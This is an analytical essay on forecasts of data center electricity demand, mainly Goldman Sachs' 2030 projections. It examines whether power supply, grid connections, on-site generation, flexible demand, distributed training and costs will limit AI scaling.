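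The IEA's forecast implies that growth will slow. If data center use kept growing 17% a year from about 485 TWh in 2025, it would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, almost exactly Goldman's original total. Reaching 1,000 TWh would require growth of a little under 16% a year. Technology companies' budgets are still rising steeply, so an early slowdown would probably have to come from shortages rather than a lack of money.

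### Earlier forecasts that were far too high

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have a poor record, which is a serious reason to doubt all of these numbers. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that computers and the internet would use half of it within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and colleagues checked the calculation and found the internet figure about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical personal computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, several times what they actually used. Later research put all office and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity.

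A more careful forecast by the US Environmental Protection Agency also failed. In 2007 the agency warned that data centers' electricity use could nearly double in five years if recent trends continued, but Koomey found in 2011 that American use had grown by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010. The recession had reduced demand for servers, and companies had learned to run more work on each machine. Koomey and other researchers later documented how little global use rose in the 2010s, and Goldman's analysts relied on that work for their history of flat demand.

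The 1999 mistake was about how much electricity computers were already using, so measurement could quickly expose it. Estimates of current use now differ by perhaps a quarter, compared with a factor of eight then. The 2007 mistake is the more relevant warning because it came from extending a real trend and underestimating how fast companies would improve efficiency. Goldman's 2026 forecasts could fail in the same way if AI companies learned to do much more with their existing servers, or if customer demand fell short of their expectations.

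Despite rapid gains in efficiency, data centers' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, faster than Goldman's original forecast required. According to 中财网, Goldman's analysts estimate that US data center demand will grow by nearly 30% in 2026 and account for more than a third of the increase in the country's electricity demand.

Past growth in data center power use supports Goldman's 2024 forecast much better than its latest one. Growth at the 2025 rate would be enough to reach the 2024 forecast of about 1,050 TWh by 2030. Reaching the latest forecast of 1,640 TWh would take growth of 22% a year from Goldman's implied level for 2025, or nearly 28% a year from the IEA's. Global use has not yet grown that fast in any year the IEA has recorded.

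## Does the forecast show that power will limit AI scaling?

AI scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, in training or in use. The argument that electricity will limit it has four premises:

1. AI progress requires fast-growing computing power.
2. Efficiency gains will not offset that growth, so AI's electricity use must rise.
3. The power industry cannot supply the electricity fast enough.
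4. AI developers cannot work around the shortage.

Goldman's 2024 forecast is evidence that electricity use will rise. It can't show that there will be a shortage, because data centers can only use 1,050 TWh in 2030 if someone generates and delivers that much.

### Who makes the argument

In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, call electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. They write that the largest cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own. Their demand figures come from LBNL and from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip orders and individual data centers.

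Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used public data and its own research to predict that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. IFP, another think tank, argued that staying at the forefront would probably require five-gigawatt clusters within five years, because the computing used to train the leading models was growing about fivefold a year. RAND, a research organization, extrapolated the growth in AI chip supply and estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, according to its *Policy Currents* (2025).

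The 160% figure is less important to this debate than its fame suggests. Goldman's investment bankers use it in their 2025 brochure to argue that power is a bottleneck. But in 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used Goldman's US forecast for almost the opposite purpose, as a guide to how much power developers could get.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations), roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.

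Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by starting from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would involve 5,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long, which spreads the same electricity over more days. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would rise about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts.

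To estimate supply, the researchers assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW. They cited several forecasts for that rate, including Goldman's. Other computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, it would have about 8 GW for the run, slightly more than the run needed. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the figure at 2–45 GW.

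| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the first limit developers reached, but that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely still be possible. It chose to assume that supply would not exceed forecasts by utilities and independent analysts. Goldman has since more than doubled its US forecast for 2030. Under Epoch AI's method, the higher forecast would leave more power for training, though a forecast of demand is weak evidence of how much power the grid can deliver.

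### Total demand and the largest training runs

Goldman's forecast supports the claim about efficiency only for data centers as a whole. The power needed to train the leading models has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, it was doubling every year as of 2025, while AI hardware became about 40% more efficient a year. Doubling every year for seven years would be a 128-fold increase, compared with the 2.6-fold increase in Goldman's forecast.

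Training is also only part of AI's electricity use. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each accounted for about a third. A global total doesn't show whether one company can find 6 GW for one training run, because the same total could come from thousands of ordinary buildings or from a few enormous campuses, which are much harder to connect to the grid.

The forecast also doesn't show whether AI progress requires more computing. In a discussion of *Actually, power plants may be an AI training bottleneck*, one commenter argued that scarce electricity would push companies to look for methods that need less computing. If they succeeded, progress could continue with slower growth in power use.

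### What Goldman's analysts thought about supply in 2024

Davenport and colleagues considered whether supply would hold data centers back. Utilities told them they had no material concerns about obtaining power plant or transmission equipment over the next five years. The analysts were more concerned about long queues for grid connections and slow permits for transmission lines. They also found that gas pipelines took about four years on average from announcement to operation, so one announced in 2024 would not open until about 2028.

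Despite these concerns, Goldman's analysts did not forecast a power shortage. They treated budgets as the limit on server sales, and their thought experiment about a customer's choice of servers did not include limits on power plants, transmission or grid connections.

Their case study of Dominion, the Northern Virginia utility, shows how a local shortage can arise and ease. In 2022 Dominion warned that it lacked the transmission capacity to serve new data centers in eastern Loudoun County. It paused new data center connections there but kept supplying existing data centers and the rest of its territory. Dominion decided that two new high-voltage lines would solve the problem, and it worked with PJM, the regional grid operator, to speed up approval. By early 2024 one line was under construction and the pause was over.

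Data center demand in Dominion's territory grew nearly 24% a year from 2017 to 2023 despite the pause. The analysts concluded that utilities, regulators and grid operators could solve such problems by working together. That was too optimistic for Northern Virginia, where CSIS later found that new data centers faced waits of up to seven years for power.

### Delays and cancellations

Equipment has also become much harder to get than utilities expected in 2024. 赵 reports that one large turbine maker expected to have sold half of its 2031 output by the end of 2026, and that electricians and welders were scarce. Goldman's analysts thought the difficulty was building everything in time, but they still did not forecast nationwide blackouts.

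Historically, only about 72% of data centers due within a year opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The bank's commodities analysts assumed that about 60% of the capacity planned for the next year would open on time, and about 50% over the next two years. Shortages of supplies and labor were the most common causes of delay. Some planned projects were also unlikely ever to be built, because developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site.

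Even after allowing for these delays, the analysts expected US data center demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. That implied a 32% rise in 2026, and by late November demand and capacity were up nearly 30%, according to a Goldman note reported by Business Standard. Goldman thinks 52 GW could open in 2028. If only half of that opened on time, it would still be three times the 8.5 GW added in 2025.

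Goldman's bankers were gloomier in October 2026. Mills quotes Jason Tofsky, who leads the bank's digital infrastructure investment banking, calling power "probably the forever bottleneck". The typical wait between applying for a grid connection and starting operation was about five years, and 86 projects had been canceled or significantly delayed since January.

But Goldman linked 76 of those 86 projects directly to local opposition, so the cancellations are poor evidence that the country can't generate enough electricity. The opposition is partly about power, since residents worry about higher bills and blackouts as well as water use, noise and pollution. More than 300 local and regional moratoriums on data centers were in force by September, and Goldman's George Lee warned that politics could become the final constraint. The analysts expected projects to move to places with friendlier regulators,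 in which case many of the canceled projects would be built elsewhere.

### How much power the US could add

Estimates of spare US generating capacity differ widely. S&P Global found a surplus of about 70 GW in the hours when supply is tightest, compared with requests for about 85 GW of new data centers by 2030. CSIS concluded that the country had effectively no spare capacity. The estimates probably differ partly because the two organizations count different amounts of the surplus as a necessary reserve for plant failures and extreme weather.

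New plants will help, but by less than their planned capacity suggests. RAND counted plans for 300 GW of new capacity by 2030, about half of it behind the meter. According to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*, RAND reduced this to 82 GW after allowing for unfinished projects, plant retirements and reliability. Goldman's September forecast has US data centers adding about 77 GW between 2025 and 2030, which is nearly as much. Factories, vehicles and buildings will also need some of the new supply, so a shortage is plausible.

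Better rules could change that balance. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that a combination of reforms could make 92–297 GW available by 2030. The largest gain, 65–130 GW, could come from faster and more flexible grid connections. For example, a new plant can use spare connection capacity at an existing site instead of joining the main queue. RAND's range is wide because much depends on how quickly governments and utilities act.

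Even a national surplus would leave some regions short. Goldman's commodities analysts expected the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest to face higher reliability risks and perhaps turn some data centers away. Texas and Georgia had planned enough new power plants to limit the strain. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, also attribute regional strain to the clustering of AI data centers.

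### Generating power on site

Companies that can't get a grid connection in time can build their own power plants. SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI power, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. That is far more than the 30 GW of on-site gas capacity Goldman expected in 2030, though an order can take years to become a working plant.

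On-site plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but not for turbines and transformers. The IEA tracked on-site gas projects by satellite and found that many were still at an early stage. AI data centers can also change their power use faster than gas plants can easily adjust, so developers increasingly need batteries too. These problems make on-site power slower and more expensive than the order books suggest, but they don't rule it out.

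### Pausing work when the grid is busy

Utilities build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand, such as the hottest summer afternoons, so much of it sits idle the rest of the year. In *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute paper, Long and Lee (2025) argue that AI companies could use this idle capacity if they agreed to cut their demand at peak times.

Their figures come from a Duke University study, which found that the US grid could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up the equivalent of about 22 hours of power a year (99.75% availability). At 99% availability, the figure rose to 126 GW. Interruptions would typically last about two hours, and data centers could keep at least half their normal load during most of them.

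AI suits this arrangement better than most computing does. A company can save a partly trained model, pause training, and resume later. It can also send users' requests to a data center in another region. A signal takes about 170 milliseconds to travel from New York to Tokyo, a small delay when a long chatbot answer takes 20 seconds.

The 76 GW is almost as much as Goldman expects US data centers to add by 2030, but companies won't be able to use all of it. The capacity is spread across the country, and the lines near a particular site may not be able to carry the extra load. Utilities must also agree to such contracts. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to be more widely used than flexible demand.

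### Spreading training over several sites

A developer that can't find 10 GW of power in one place could split a training run among smaller data centers. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov designed a 10 GW run using 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern US. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of training data. The sites would then exchange results and update every copy before starting the next batch.

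The main risk is that the chips sit idle while the sites communicate. In the design, each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, and the exchange between sites takes less than a quarter of a second over 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. Communication would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

This is a design rather than a working system, and those particular gas plants may not have power to offer. Splitting a run also adds engineering problems, points of failure and permits. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer large campuses as long as they could find sites. But parts of the method are already in use. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Sevilla and Troynikov concluded that power was "unlikely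 to significantly slow AI scaling".

### Building in other countries

A power shortage in one country doesn't limit AI scaling worldwide if companies can build elsewhere. RAND (2025) warns that American companies might move operations abroad if they can't get reliable, affordable electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers.

Moving abroad would take time, because the US had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI also judged in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the overall expansion. CSIS and RAND are mainly concerned with American leadership, which a domestic power shortage could weaken even if AI continued to scale elsewhere.

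### Why developers can pay more for electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. In 2024 Epoch AI put the price of an NVIDIA H100 chip at about $30,000 and its power demand, including cooling and supporting equipment, at 1.7 kW. Running the chip at full power for a year costs about $1,300 at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate data centers typically paid. If the chip lasts five years, it loses about $6,000 in value each year, even if no one uses it.

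A company with chips waiting for power has good reason to pay several times the usual price for electricity. xAI did so in Memphis, where it rented portable gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. Epoch AI calculated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030 because the price of computing would fall faster than the energy it uses.

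Money helps less when the necessary equipment doesn't exist. A company that outbids a rival for a turbine gets power sooner, but the total supply of turbines grows only when manufacturers expand. Transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete, however much the customer pays. Paying more helps more with quick substitutes, such as small generators and batteries.

### Whether power has slowed frontier training

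Some companies have built less than they wanted because they couldn't get enough power. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in April 2024 that the company would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Large projects also take years to complete. By April 2026, Stargate, the $500 billion data center program led by OpenAI and its partners, had 0.3 GW operating in Texas, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

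Even so, AI computing shows no clear slowdown in growth. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, so electricity was not the only limit.

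AI data centers have also grown faster than one projection that analysts considered alarming. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) projected that they would reach about 21 GW in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that they reached about 30 GW by the end of that year, though the two may define capacity differently. Reaching the 327 GW that RAND projected for 2030, which the ITU report cites, would still require an elevenfold increase. None of this evidence shows how fast AI would have grown with unlimited power.

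A delay can matter a great deal without limiting how far AI can eventually scale. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, a one-year delay leaves developers with a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have had on a given date, but they still reach the same scale a year later. Delays that lengthen as projects get bigger are more serious because they reduce the growth rate. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* gives the example of a tenfold increase in chips that takes four years to build, which is growth of only 1.8-fold a year.

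If the power used by the largest AI training run kept doubling every year, it would eventually reach a physical limit. Starting from 6 GW in 2030, it would reach 384 GW in 2036, about four-fifths of the average output of all US power plants in 2023. Developers might run out of money first, since the chips alone would cost around $6.5 trillion at Epoch AI's 2024 figure of about $17,000 of chips per kilowatt.
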